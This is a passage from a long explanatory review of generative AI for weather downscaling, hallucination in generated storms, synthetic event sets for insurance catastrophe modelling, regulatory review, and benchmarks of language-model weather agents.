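| Asym | one map a day, with a loss function suited to heavy rain | 3.50 mm | under 10 seconds |
| B-Gamma | a probability distribution for each cell, sampled separately | 3.48 mm | under 1 minute |
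| ParamDiffusion | diffusion, starting from B-Gamma's distributions | 3.29 mm | 16 hours |
| CPMGEM | diffusion directly from the coarse weather | 3.18 mm | 48 hours |

For the last three, the error is for the average of 50 simulations. Generating all 50 on one graphics processor would take about 33 days with ParamDiffusion and 100 days with CPMGEM. Both use 1,000 noise-removal steps, though fewer would probably be enough.

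For that period, the diffusion models produce rain maps with the right amount of detail at every scale and realistic statistics, including those for heavy rain over neighbouring cells. B-Gamma gets the statistics of single cells about right, but its maps are speckled because it draws each cell independently. Asym's maps are too smooth, but its heavy rain is better than one might expect, with the amount exceeded on only 1% of wet days at most 13% too low in about 95% of cells. Legasa and colleagues argue that earlier work overstated the value of diffusion models by comparing them only with networks trained on squared error.

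The team also generated 1,000 maps for each of eight days, five of them extreme. On the hardest day, in the simulated October of 2098, one cell received 268.5 mm of rain while the region averaged 4.8 mm. Even after averaging over three-by-three blocks of cells, the regional model's rain exceeded the wettest of ParamDiffusion's 1,000 maps by up to 50.6 mm, and CPMGEM's by up to 54.9 mm. Some maps contained an intense storm, but in the wrong area.

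The coarse data probably contains too little information about such a storm. A cell 150 km wide can show that the air is moist and unstable, but not where winds will meet and keep producing rain over the same valley. The networks also had few storms of this size to learn from.

The test is harsher than it looks because the team chose the day with the highest rainfall anywhere in 96 years. Even with 1,000 samples from a perfect emulator, the true value would exceed all of them about once in 1,001 days, or on about 35 days in each cell over 96 years. The chosen day is quite likely to be one of those days. A fairer test would count how often the true value exceeds every sample across all days. Until someone has done that, Legasa and colleagues are sensible to conclude that these emulators can't yet replace the regional model for the most severe local rain, because nobody has shown that the emulators'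 probabilities are right for such rain.

### Rain conditioned on a foundation model

How the network receives the coarse weather also affects the extremes. *Precipitation Downscaling Using Foundation Model-Conditioned Diffusion* (Ribeiro, Guevara and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of supplying it for the Colorado River Basin. The simplest stacks the coarse maps on top of the noisy rain map. The other two use cross-attention:

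output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q comes from the partly finished rain map, K and V come from an encoded version of the coarse weather, and d is the length of the lists of numbers being compared. For each place on the rain map, the formula calculates how relevant each part of the coarse weather is and takes a weighted average. One version trains a small encoder from scratch to prepare the coarse weather. The other uses the encoder from Prithvi WxC, the foundation model from IBM and NASA, with its parameters frozen.

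The networks were trained on data from 1985 to 2009 and generated five maps for each day of 2013 to 2015. Stacking had the best CRPS, 0.511, compared with 0.557 for Prithvi WxC and 0.581 for the small encoder. But stacking produced almost no rain above 100 mm a day. The small encoder produced about 17% as many such cases as the reference data, and Prithvi WxC produced more than half as many.

CRPS may have favoured the smooth maps here. Judging by its formula, the team calculated CRPS in the standard way from only five samples. This makes a perfect generator score 20% worse than it would with very many samples, but does not penalise one that produces five identical maps. The evidence on extremes is also thin, because the reference contains only 263 cases above 100 mm, each a single cell on a single day, and many of them probably come from the same few storms.

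Prithvi WxC was most useful when rain data were scarce. With ten years of training data, it reproduced the texture of rain better than stacking did with 25, while the small encoder needed 20 years to do so. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining than most tests of Aurora do, because the rest of the network is the same. But the Prithvi WxC encoder is much larger than the small one, so its size may also have helped. Ribeiro and colleagues haven't tested any of the versions on a future climate.

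### Which invented storms are errors

In text, a hallucination is a false statement, such as one containing an invented place name. A downscaling network is supposed to generate detail that its coarse input lacks, so a storm in its output that nobody observed isn't necessarily a mistake. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) gives a definition that can be adapted to weather. An output is a hallucination if it misrepresents its subject, nobody intended the distortion as a simplification, and the model produced the error itself instead of inheriting it from its training data or input.

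A downscaled map is meant to show one local state that could have occurred with the given coarse state. It is therefore a hallucination if the two states couldn't have occurred together and the generator caused the conflict. Legasa and colleagues use the word in much the same way.

Suppose CorrDiff puts a shower 10 km from where it fell. ERA5's cells are 25 km wide, so they usually can't determine the position that closely, and the map is a legitimate sample. It becomes an error if someone presents it as a record of where the rain fell. It may also be an error if the terrain determines the position. When moist wind blows steadily against a mountain range, most of the rain falls on the windward side, and moving it 10 km could put it in the dry area behind the ridge.

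Suppose the network generates a thunderstorm where the coarse data show stable air. If air at 15 °C near the ground rises a kilometre, it cools to about 5 °C, or to about 10 °C if its moisture condenses on the way. If the surrounding air at that height is 12 °C, the rising air is colder and denser, so it sinks back. If the air is this stable at every height where a storm could start, the coarse data rule out the storm, and the generated storm is a hallucination.

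In practice the line is less sharp, because the coarse temperature is an average. A cell 150 km wide can be slightly stable on average and still contain a hot slope where a storm could form, so a strict filter would delete some storms that could really occur. A storm can be ruled out only if the air is stable by more than the usual variation within a cell.

The third condition matters when deciding what to fix. If a global climate model wrongly supplies warm, moist air and the network generates a storm from it, the storm is false but the network has worked properly, so retraining it wouldn't help.

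Rathkopf contrasts this definition with one by Aithal and colleagues, who count an output as a hallucination if it would be very rare in the network's real training data. They also found that while the network generates such an output, its estimate of the finished result tends to fluctuate more than usual. In simple experiments, they used this to remove 95% of these hallucinations. In climate work, such a filter might delete record rain in a warmer world because the training data contain nothing like it. It could also keep the thunderstorm under stable air, because thunderstorms are common in the data, though not on days with stable air.

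### What the checks miss

Weather stations provide the most direct evidence, but comparing them with generated maps cell by cell punishes a displaced shower twice, once where the rain fell and once where it didn't. The fractions skill score avoids this by comparing the share of wet cells in a wider area:

FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²)

Here f is the generated share, o is the observed share, and the sums run over all the areas compared. If the observed shower covers one cell and the generated shower covers the next, the score is 0 when cells are compared individually and 1 when the comparison uses a block containing both. Using the wider block removes the penalty for an error that couldn't be avoided with the coarse data, but also for one that moves the rain into another river's catchment.

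Station measurements can show whether a generator gets the frequency of different weather right at those sites, but not whether a particular sample was possible, because the weather that occurred is only one of the possibilities. The main scores for CorrDiff, the French emulators and the Colorado networks don't test even those frequencies, because they use the output of a physics-based model as the reference instead of station measurements. ERA5-Land, the reference for Colorado, doesn't directly use rain measurements.

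Physical laws can expose an impossible map without any observation of that day. In most weather, for example, the temperature of a layer of air determines its thickness:

thickness = (R × T / g) × ln(p₁/p₂)

R is the gas constant for air, T the layer's average temperature in kelvin, g the acceleration due to gravity, and p₁ and p₂ the pressures at the bottom and top. Between 850 and 500 hPa, air at 0 °C makes a layer about 4,240 m thick, and each extra degree adds about 16 m. A generated layer that is 10 °C warmer but no thicker is physically inconsistent, even though each value is normal by itself. Rathkopf uses a violation of this relationship as the example of a mistake that a diffusion model could make without anyone noticing.

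Such a check works only if the generator produces the necessary variables. CorrDiff generates surface weather and radar reflectivity, which aren't enough to calculate the thickness of an atmospheric layer or trace the source of a storm's water. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025) extends the method to variables higher in the atmosphere, which should make more checks possible. Output can also satisfy conservation laws and still be wrong. For example, a generated storm can contain exactly as much water as flowed into it but appear where the air is too stable for it to form.

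Spatial statistics have a different weakness, which is that they can miss rain in the wrong place. If you flip a rain map from left to right, its radially averaged power spectrum stays the same, even though the rain may now fall on the sea instead of the mountains. A generator could therefore match the observed spectrum perfectly while producing realistic maps of the wrong day's weather.

One of the four versions Ribeiro and colleagues tested was a network that received no information about the day's weather. Its samples were the best calibrated of the four, judged by the rank histogram, but its CRPS was about twice as bad as the others'. Checking whether samples change with the weather as they should therefore requires a separate test from the rank histogram.

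*SEEDS* (2023) includes a test for hallucination under the heading "Hallucination or In-filling?". SEEDS is a diffusion model from Google that takes two members of the US physics-based ensemble and generates hundreds more. For forecasts four to ten days ahead, the spread of the generated members was closer to that of the full 31-member ensemble than either the spread of the two original members or the usual spread for the season. The generated members therefore contained real information about how uncertain each forecast was, though the test can't show that every member is physically possible.

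### An argument for trusting an opaque generator

Rathkopf argues that scientists can draw reliable conclusions from generative models that nobody fully understands. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Any generative model with complex outputs will sometimes hallucinate.
2. Nobody can trace a hallucination to a particular part of the network and repair it there.
3. A good record is not enough, because it counts only if future conditions resemble those of the test in the ways that matter.
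4. Where scientists already understand the subject well, they can use that knowledge to remove bad outputs or to limit what people conclude from them.
5. Conclusions from the whole procedure can therefore be reliable even though the network still hallucinates.

The first step rests partly on the number of possible outputs. One CorrDiff map contains about 800,000 values, and three years of hourly training data contain only about 26,000 maps, too few to determine which of the possible combinations are real. Neural networks also learn smooth functions, so they tend to fill the gaps between separate kinds of example with mixtures that may not exist. These are good reasons to expect some hallucinations, but they don't show how many. The frequency matters because one impossible map in twenty could ruin a flood study, while one in a million would hardly affect it.

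The fourth step matters most. Rathkopf's first example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules and sometimes invents a neat structure for a part that has no fixed shape. The program generates many candidate structures and ranks them using a separate estimate of their errors and rules from chemistry, such as a penalty for overlapping atoms. It also marks the least certain parts of the chosen structure.

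SEEDS, the second example, doesn't remove suspect outputs. Rathkopf argues that impossible members do little harm in an ensemble of 512 if they are not too common or too similar to each other, and that tests on past weather show whether the resulting probabilities are reliable.

The argument about dilution works for common events but not for rare ones. Suppose 1% of the ensemble members hallucinate extreme rain. If the true chance of extreme rain is 30%, the estimate rises only to about 31%. If the true chance is 0.5%, the estimate rises to about 1.5%, three times too high. Anyone who uses the worst member as a scenario is also especially likely to pick a hallucination.

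Forecasting rare events is one of the main reasons for generating so many members. A week before the extreme heat in Lisbon on 14 July 2022, none of the 31 physics-based members reached the observed temperature, while ensembles of 16,384 generated members covered that temperature much better. One event is not enough to show that the forecast probability was right. *SEEDS* also tests extremes over many days, but it defines them as values at least two standard deviations from normal, which occur about 2% of the time on each side of a bell curve. Those results support its probabilities for unusual weather but not for a once-in-a-century heatwave.

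On a view that Rathkopf attributes to Duede, AI only suggests hypotheses, and later observations justify believing them. Rathkopf replies that these two stages overlap, because scientists already need some reason to think an output is reliable when they decide what to do with it. The dispute has few practical consequences for weather forecasts, since observations arrive within days either way, but it matters much more for climate projections.

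### Downscaling the rain of 2080

For recent weather, observations can correct a generator as well as test it. Chakraborty, Arcomano and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Atmospheric Super-Resolution with Deep Generative Models*, use a diffusion model to reconstruct global weather from coarse maps and scattered weather-balloon measurements. As in WIND, the program steers the maps towards the known values. A projection for 2080 can't be corrected this way because there are no measurements from that year yet.

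Part of Rathkopf's fourth step still works without one. Rising air will obey the same laws in a warmer climate, so scientists can still reject a thunderstorm under very stable air or a warm layer that is too thin. These checks remove impossible maps but can't show how often the possible ones should occur. If a generator produces a 150 mm downpour over Lyon once in 20 years and the real frequency will be once in 60, all its storms may pass the physical checks, and the city would still build its drains for the wrong risk.

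Testing a generator on past weather doesn't establish that its local detail will be reliable in a warmer climate. A generator trained on ERA5 has learned how local rain accompanied the coarse weather of recent decades. In a warmer climate, the same coarse wind and pressure could bring heavier and more concentrated showers. To use the past record as evidence, scientists would need to know whether and how this relationship changes. For the most intense local rain, that is a large part of what they want to learn from downscaling. Mardani and colleagues list future climates among the problems still to be solved for CorrDiff.

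The French emulators avoid some of this difficulty because they trained on simulations up to 2100. But their training scenario was generally warmer than the test scenario, so the test didn't require them to go beyond the climates in their training data. Their coarse input also came from the regional model itself. In practice it would come from a global climate model, whose errors were not in the training data.

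That test compared the emulators with the regional model, so a good score shows only that an emulator reproduces that model. The regional model's cells are 12.5 km wide, too coarse to simulate individual thunderstorms directly, so it uses approximate formulas for them. The 268.5 mm in 2098 that the emulators failed to match is a value simulated by this model, not an observation.

An emulator could still be useful for screening. A climate service could use it to generate thousands of years of daily rain, then pick the most extreme days and a random sample of the rest, and simulate them with a detailed regional model that represents thunderstorms directly. Comparing the results on the extreme days would reveal storms that appear only in the emulator's output, and the random sample would give some idea of how many storms the emulator had missed. Scientists would still have to check the detailed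 model, for instance against the changes in heavy rain that stations have recorded.

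## Synthetic storms for insurers

Insurers need thousands of years of weather data because they have to price the risk of floods and hurricanes that may never have occurred in the places they cover. They have used synthetic storms since the 1980s, and several firms now generate them with AI. The price depends on how often each kind of storm occurs, so even realistic-looking storms can lead an insurer to charge too little if their frequencies are wrong.

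### From imagined years to a price

A catastrophe model estimates what natural disasters would cost an insurer. *Using an ensemble of flood catastrophe models* (Lamb, Haylock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tool that calculates the impact of thousands of years of synthetic events on a portfolio. Together, these events are called the event set. The flood modeller Fathom, for example, uses millions of events to represent 10,000 years.

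For each event, the model calculates the hazard at every insured building, then the damage, then the insurer's share. A metre of water might do damage worth 30% of a $300,000 house, or $90,000. If the owner pays the first $10,000, the insurer pays $80,000. Adding up the buildings gives the loss for the event, and adding up the events gives the loss L for each simulated year. Over N years,

average annual loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N

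Verisk, one of the largest modelling firms, puts the insured average annual loss from natural catastrophes at $171 billion worldwide, $117 billion of it in the United States, according to Insurance Thought Leadership.

Insurers can estimate rare losses by ranking the simulated years by loss. In 10,000 simulated years, the 100th-largest annual loss is roughly the 100-year loss. Insurers use such figures to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. For example, a reinsurance contract might pay $100 million in any year when losses exceed a set threshold. If losses exceed it in 50 of the 10,000 years, the expected payout is $500,000 a year, and the reinsurer adds its costs and a margin for risk to set the price. If the true frequency is twice as high, the expected payout is $1 million a year and the reinsurer will probably lose money on the contract.

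The events also have to be realistic over wide areas. If two towns each have a 1% chance a year of a $50 million flood, the average annual loss is $1 million whether or not they flood together. But the insurer faces a $100 million loss once a century on average if the same storm always floods both towns, compared with once in 10,000 years if the floods are independent.

### Synthetic events before AI

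Reliable weather records go back only about a century, as PropertyCasualty360 (2026) notes, and past insurance claims reflect the buildings that stood at the time. Modellers therefore fit statistical distributions to the properties of past storms and draw new storms from those distributions. Rosanes (2026) reports that this works reasonably well for hurricanes, which weaken predictably after landfall. It works less well for severe thunderstorms, which are very local and develop quickly.

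That argument comes from a white paper by the modelling firm Karen Clark & Company (KCC). Mixides (2026), in *AI reshaping cat modelling as re/insurers seek more current risk insight*, reports that KCC sees the industry moving from statistical methods to physical models enhanced by AI. KCC sells catastrophe models, so it has an interest in persuading insurers that older ones are out of date. Rosanes also points out that construction costs and litigation account for 80–90% of the long-term rise in US losses from these storms. Better storm simulations would not correct an outdated estimate of the cost of a new roof.

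Modellers can also take events from a physics-based climate model, but simulating tens of thousands of years on a fine grid takes too much computing. One compromise is to use AI only for the fine detail. Rasheeda Satheesh, Sokol and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-based downscaling tool to generate a large ensemble*, trained a generative network to add fine-scale gusts to European winter storms from an existing ensemble of simulations. The ensemble still determines how often storms occur, and the network affects only their local winds.

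### What the firms have built and disclosed

Fathom goes further and generates the weather itself. The reinsurer Swiss Re bought the company in December 2023, and Fathom (2026) says the two companies are building flood event sets that cover 50,000 years. Swiss Re says it has begun using Fathom's data in the internal models it uses for underwriting and capital management.

*Fast emulation of climate models for precipitation and flood impact modelling* (Marshall, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage, in which a diffusion model trained on output from CESM2, a physics-based climate model, generates daily weather over Europe on a grid of about 100 km. The model generates each time step from the preceding ones, so a storm can continue from one day to the next. *Generating extreme floods using multi-millennial high-resolution simulations* (Addor, Hoch and colleagues, 2026) describes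 the later stages, in which a second diffusion model, trained on reanalysis, sharpens the maps to about 10 km and a hydrological model turns the weather into river flow.

Fathom's scientists have disclosed some of their checks. Marshall and colleagues found that floods calculated from the generated weather were statistically consistent with those calculated from CESM2. This shows that the generated weather imitates CESM2 well, but not that CESM2 is accurate. Addor and colleagues report that the whole chain reproduces the frequency and severity of floods in the United Kingdom. This test is more relevant, but their conference abstract gives no figures.

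Fathom's *EGU 2026* (2026) also says that the company ensures the events are physically plausible by feeding them into hydrological models. This check is weaker than it sounds, because a river model will calculate a flood from any rain it receives, even rain from an impossible storm. The comparison of Fathom's sharpened rain with a detailed physics-based regional model is better evidence. Fathom says the two agree closely on how heavy rain will change.

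Other firms disclose less. Verisk says physics remains the core of its catastrophe models and it uses AI within that framework. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* reports that Verisk uses generative AI to model extreme wind and rain together, and that Moody's uses AI to estimate losses from satellite images after a disaster. Moody's estimates are for real disasters, so insurers can eventually compare them with actual claims.

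The reinsurer Gen Re claims that AI ensembles, which take little compute to run, "materially improve tail quantification", meaning estimates of rare, severe losses. Its evidence is GenCast's record on forecasts up to 15 days ahead. That record supports using the ensembles to estimate next week's insurance claims from an approaching storm, but it provides very little evidence about how often such a storm will occur in the next century. According to an essay from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026), AI models given unfamiliar inputs tend to drift back towards the average of their training data, whereas catastrophe modelling has to extrapolate.

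### Where the warning about hallucination came from

In mid-2026 several outlets reported that AI catastrophe models can hallucinate. The Decoder and PropertyCasualty360 were both summarising one *Financial Times* article. The only source either names for the warning is Oliver Wing, Fathom's chief scientific officer, who said, "You can hallucinate some absolute slop using these techniques."

Wing's firm, Fathom, sells these techniques, which makes the admission more credible, but the admission also helps Fathom advertise its own checks. Neither account includes a specific example of a false storm, an estimate of how common such storms are, or a case of an insurer losing money because of one. The report therefore shows that an experienced modeller considers the problem real, but not how large it is.

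As in weather ensembles, a few impossible storms distort estimates of the rarest events most. A set of 10,000 simulated years should contain about ten 1,000-year floods, so ten impossible storms that each cause a flood of that size would double the count. Physical checks can catch some of these. Storms missing from the set are harder to notice, and insurers have less reason to look for them because their absence lowers the loss estimate. One anonymous modeller told the *Financial Times* that insurers generally buy the model with the lower loss estimate because it lets them do more business. This is only one person's opinion, but the incentive is plausible.

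### Ten thousand years from forty

A 40-year record will probably contain no 100-year event, whereas 10,000 generated years should contain about 100. But if the generator produces such events at half the true rate, those 10,000 years will contain only about 50. The table shows what an analyst would conclude from such a generator when the true return period is 100 years.

| Generated years | Events found, on average | Estimated return period | 95% range for that estimate |
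|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 200 years | 86–620 years |
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 years | 150–270 years |
| 100,000 | 500 | 200 years | 183–219 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 200 years | 195–206 years |

With 1,000 years, the range is wide enough to include the truth. With 10,000 it isn't, and further samples only make the analyst more certain of the wrong answer. If p is the true yearly chance of the event, q the generator's chance and n the number of generated years, then

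expected squared error = (q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n

The first term is the model error and the second is the sampling error. Only the sampling error shrinks as n grows. In this example the two are equal after about 200 years. At 10,000 years, sampling error is only 2% of the total.

Very large event sets are still useful. An insurer with buildings in hundreds of river basins needs many simulated years to see which basins flood together, and estimating a 10,000-year loss takes far more than 10,000 simulated years. Marshall and colleagues want more than 50,000 years for such reasons.

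How much the generated years can add about rare events depends on the generator's training data. Forty years of local weather contain few such events, but a generator trained on global weather can also learn from similar storms elsewhere, within the limits shown by the FourCastNet experiment. Fathom's generator learned from about 1,000 years of climate simulations, according to The Decoder, so its output also reflects the equations in CESM2, which add real information but also bring that model's errors. Fathom says its new event sets "remove historical biases", but they partly replace the chance features of a short record with the biases of a climate model.

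### Huge ensembles

Another approach is to run an AI forecasting model thousands of times. Operational ensembles have at most about 100 members. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, 2024) uses a Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), a fast network from Nvidia's FourCastNet family, to make ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 members practical.

The network is deterministic, so the ensemble gets its variety from separately trained copies of the network, as in WeatherNext 2, and from small changes to the starting weather. To choose these changes, the program runs two slightly different forecasts, scales down the difference between them, adds it to the weather and repeats. After a few rounds, the remaining difference is the kind of error that grows fastest. In tests, individual members kept the same amount of detail throughout the forecast, and the ensemble's warnings of extreme weather were similar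 to those of the IFS ensemble.

*Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) then made 7,424-member forecasts from every day of summer 2023. In each forecast, an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance in the model will appear in about seven members. Because all the forecasts started from one summer's weather, they show what else could have happened in 2023, but counting their heatwaves doesn't give the return period of a heatwave in an ordinary year.

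### A thousand winters over the Elbe

To get closer to an ordinary year, researchers can let the forecasts run on until the starting weather hardly matters. Ashcroft, Poulston and colleagues (2026) did this for the river Elbe in *Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk*, a study by the flood modeller JBA and Nvidia. They took eight days in November 2023, made nine versions of each day's weather, and ran 14 copies of the SFNO from each version to the end of February, which gave 1,008 simulated winters. A second network estimated the rain from the other variables. Simulating the weather took 112 hours on a graphics processor.

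The team then fed the winters into a river-flow model, combining each one with the soil and river conditions of 43 past Decembers to produce 43,344 seasons of flow. They also compared the rain in these winters with the rain in 1,000 winters generated by a statistical method that flood modellers already use. That method shifts the centres of past storms, changes their severity, and works out the rain elsewhere from how extremes at different places have coincided in the past.

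| Property | Statistical method | AI winters |
|---|---|---|
| Average rain on wet days | close to the reference | slightly too low in the wettest areas |
| Tendency of distant places to have extreme rain together | close to the reference | close to the reference |
| Length of wet spells at Dresden | similar to the reference | too many last only one day |
| Rain expected once in 100 years | mostly too heavy | too light where extremes are heaviest, too heavy where they are lightest |
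| Variety of storm patterns | covers 50.1% of a simplified map of patterns | covers 80.9% |

The statistical method exaggerated the extremes, probably because it kept reusing the few worst storms in the record, and it often put the rain in nearly the same place. The AI storms varied more. The historical record covers just 18.8% of the map of patterns, but it contains only 44 winters, and a larger sample would cover more anyway. As Ashcroft and colleagues say, wide coverage doesn't show that the storms are physically plausible.

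Most of the errors in the AI winters could lead an insurer to underestimate flood risk. Winter floods on the Elbe come from prolonged rain, sometimes with melting snow, so wet spells that end too soon could make floods too rare. Average river flows were also slightly too low throughout the basin. The study would miss some errors, because Ashcroft and colleagues compared the AI winters with ERA5 run through the same rain network, rather than with measured rain. Any fault in that network affects both sides of the comparison.

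At Dresden, the 95% range for heavy rain from the AI winters is much narrower than the range from the historical record and lies entirely inside it. The AI range reflects only the number of winters, so being narrower doesn't make it more accurate. All 14 networks were trained on the same years, 1979 to 2015, and all the winters started in the same week. A more realistic range would come from retraining the networks on different sets of years and measuring how much the 100-year rainfall changes.

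Ashcroft and colleagues call their work a proof of concept for the present climate. They have disclosed far more than most firms, including unfavorable results, although the full code is proprietary. The insurer AXA is using the same approach for hurricanes. The abstract *Use of NVIDIA FourCastNet model to improve tropical cyclones risk modelling* (Meynadier, Renard and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to test it on real hurricanes after 2017 and to check whether generated hurricanes of each category make landfall as often as those in the historical record. These are the right tests, particularly because the network is related to the one that failed on strong cyclones absent from its training data. A second abstract, *Estimation of extreme tropical cyclone risk using AI-weather models* (Rakotoarimanga, Meynadier and colleagues, 2026), describes thousands of synthetic seasons, but neither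 abstract gives results.

### Using AI to find the extremes and physics to simulate them

In the rare event sampling by Lancelin and colleagues, an AI model helps choose which simulations to continue, but a physics-based model produces the extremes. They estimated how often France and the US Midwest have week-long heatwaves of a given severity in PlaSim, the simplified climate model. They started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July and aimed for a heatwave beginning on 1 August. At set times, the program copied or dropped runs according to the AI model's forecasts. Copies count for less in the final estimate, so copying doesn't make heatwaves look more common than they are.

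PlaSim is cheap enough to run 50,000 times without any such selection, which gave Lancelin and colleagues a correct answer to compare with.

| Method | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim without selection | 400 | accurate only up to return periods of about 50 years |
| Selection by current temperature | 400 | levels off after about 100 years |
| Selection by AI forecast | 400 | accurate up to 50,000 years |
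| AI model alone | 50,000 | wrong even for events expected every few decades |
| Statistical extrapolation from PlaSim | 400 | range includes the right answer, but is up to four times wider than with AI selection |

The older selection method produced a false upper limit on heatwaves, because today's temperature is a poor predictor of a heatwave three weeks away. The most useful result for insurers is that the AI model alone got the return periods wrong, even with a sample 125 times as large as the guided method's. In France its curve happened to cross the correct one at about 2,000 years, so checking only that point would have made the model look accurate.

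For events with a return period of 10,000 years, the guided method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as running PlaSim alone. The gain was smaller for the precision of the French probabilities, where it peaked at 25 times and fell to 10 times for the rarest events, probably because of sampling error. The 400 runs cover about 40 simulated years and training the AI model used another 100, for a total of about 140, compared with about 5,000 for the 50,000 runs. An insurer could reuse the trained model for other regions and events.

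Because PlaSim simulates every heatwave, a poor AI forecast makes the search less efficient but doesn't create heatwaves that PlaSim couldn't produce. The pressure maps before and during the French heatwaves also matched those from the 50,000 runs. But the return periods are for PlaSim's unchanging climate, and Lancelin and colleagues say they haven't tested how well those periods represent the real world. An insurer would need to repeat the method with a much better climate model, for which it would be infeasible to do the 50,000 runs needed for the same check.

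### Rare storms for training detectors

Some synthetic storms are generated as training data and are not meant to match the frequency of real storms. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data* (Yakout, Maiti and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to produce more examples for training networks to detect rapidly strengthening cyclones. The paper's 140,514 wind-field samples include only 202 in the rarest class, compared with 79,768 in the most common. The model generates new 16-by-16-pixel samples of whichever class the user requests.

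The model gets its physical information from labels, such as the ocean, the storm's stage of development and its average wind. It is trained with the standard objective of predicting noise, which doesn't penalise wind fields that break physical laws. On average, the spectra of generated samples differ from those of real ones by 4.5 decibels, a factor of nearly three in the strength of variations at a typical scale. The samples may still be good enough for training a detector, which can be tested by checking whether the detector catches more real storms after training on them.

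An insurer can't use these storms, or the ones that StormGen and cBottle generate on request, to estimate how often such storms occur. A catastrophe model could include them only if their frequency came from another source.

### What an outside reviewer can check

Florida has the most developed public review of catastrophe models described here. In 1995 its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to help ensure that home insurance rates are neither too high nor too low. *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* establishes the commission as a panel of experts and requires insurers to use methods it has accepted when they justify their hurricane rates to the state. Insurance Journal reports that the commission has accepted new models from KCC and Cotality.

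The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) requires modellers to document the historical storms behind the model, the probability distributions of storm properties, the wind field, the uncertainty of the results and the model's ability to reproduce known losses. A team of specialists also visits each modeller. During its 2025 visit to Verisk, the team read source code to check how the model calculates surface winds (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2025).

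This review could cover an AI-generated event set. The 2025 standards include one on the use of AI and another on software engineering with AI. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Flood Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) has a matching standard on AI use. The commission had raised AI as an issue in January 2025, and its reviewers then asked another modeller, Impact Forecasting, to discuss it during their visit.

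But the commission covers only models for insurance in Florida, so it doesn't review JBA's simulated winters on the Elbe, Fathom's simulated British floods or the models that AXA and Swiss Re use internally. European supervisors approve internal models that insurers use to calculate their required capital, but this doesn't make the event sets public. Florida also lets modellers keep trade secrets, which the commission can discuss in closed meetings. These can include the comparison with claims from Citizens, the state-backed insurer.

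In November 2025 five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. Specialists in all three fields on the visiting team could still advise the commission, but the members who decide whether to accept a model lacked that expertise.

Even a full panel with access to everything would struggle to check the rarest events against history. A 100-year event has a 37% chance of not happening in a given century. In a generator that halves the event's frequency, that chance is 61%. A century without the event therefore barely distinguishes the right model from one that would halve the price of the reinsurance contract.

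Reviewers could learn much more by pooling records from many river basins. In 100 basins with 40 years of records each, there should be about 40 floods at the 100-year level. A generator that halves the frequency would predict about 20. If the basins flooded independently, chance would change the observed number by only about six either way, so the error would be obvious. But neighbouring basins often flood in the same storm, so reviewers would need basins from several regions and a wider margin. They would also have to use years that the generator wasn't trained on.

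## Chatbots and language models that write forecasts, maps and warnings

Catastrophe models and ensembles are mostly for specialists. Other people learn about a storm from a few sentences on a phone or a map on social media, and language models and image generators now produce some of those sentences and maps. A language model doesn't simulate the atmosphere, so what it writes about the weather can be no more accurate than the information it has. Test results differ greatly depending on whether the model answers from memory, is given a forecast, or can run programs on weather data.

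### Memory, supplied data and code

Suppose someone asks which European country had the highest temperature on 19 July 2022. A language model working from memory can answer only if its training text mentioned that day's heat. For an ordinary day in 1994 it probably has nothing to draw on, but it can still produce a believable number. If the prompt contains the temperatures, the model only has to find the highest one and report it correctly. Anything it adds beyond those data still comes from memory. An agent, a language model that can call software tools, can write a short program to search an archive and answer from the result. The program may contain a mistake, such as the wrong date, but anyone can inspect it and run it again.

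In *ZEPHYRUS*, Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025) measured how much the tools matter. They compiled 2,230 questions of 49 types, ranging from simple look-ups in ERA5 to full forecast reports. Five language models answered them both from memory and as agents. The agents could search ERA5, look up place names in a geographic database, check what is normal for the season, and run the AI forecasting model Stormer or a simple physics-based simulator. If a program failed, the agent received the error message and could try again up to 20 times.

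GPT-5-Mini, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, got 17% of the questions right from memory and 61.2% as an agent. The model was the same both times, so the difference comes from the data and tools. The five models gained between 28 and 44 percentage points. The 17% is a poor measure of how well the model understands weather, because hardly anyone could recall the humidity over a particular lake decades ago, and a guess can get a yes-or-no question right.

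The agents did much worse as the tasks became harder.

| Difficulty | Typical task | Correct answers, range over the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | find the place with the highest value | 76.2–90.9% |
| Medium | forecast the weather at a given place and time | 49.3–63.5% |
| Hard | detect a disaster in the data, or write an outlook | 14.2–37.7% |

The best model, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, named the right place in 90.4% of the questions whose answer was a location. That is a good result for a research assistant, but it mostly measures how well the model finds a country or sea in a dataset, which is much easier than predicting where a storm will strike. Some of the wrong answers on forecasting questions may come from errors in Stormer's forecasts.

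Writing a report was the hardest task. A language model split each report into separate claims and compared them with an expert's report on the same weather. The score combines two numbers:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the generated claims that the expert's report supports rather than contradicts, and R is the share of the expert's points that the generated report covers. If P is 60% and R is 20%, the score is 0.30. The best agent could therefore have scored 0.27 because it left out most of the expert's points, not because three-quarters of its statements were false. The score can also be too high. P excludes claims that the expert's report doesn't address, so an invented storm in a region that the expert never mentioned wouldn't lower the score.

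GPT-5.2 scored 0.43 on reports about the continental United States, but every model failed completely on global outlooks for the next three months. The tools included no seasonal forecasting system, so a human expert with only these tools would have struggled too.

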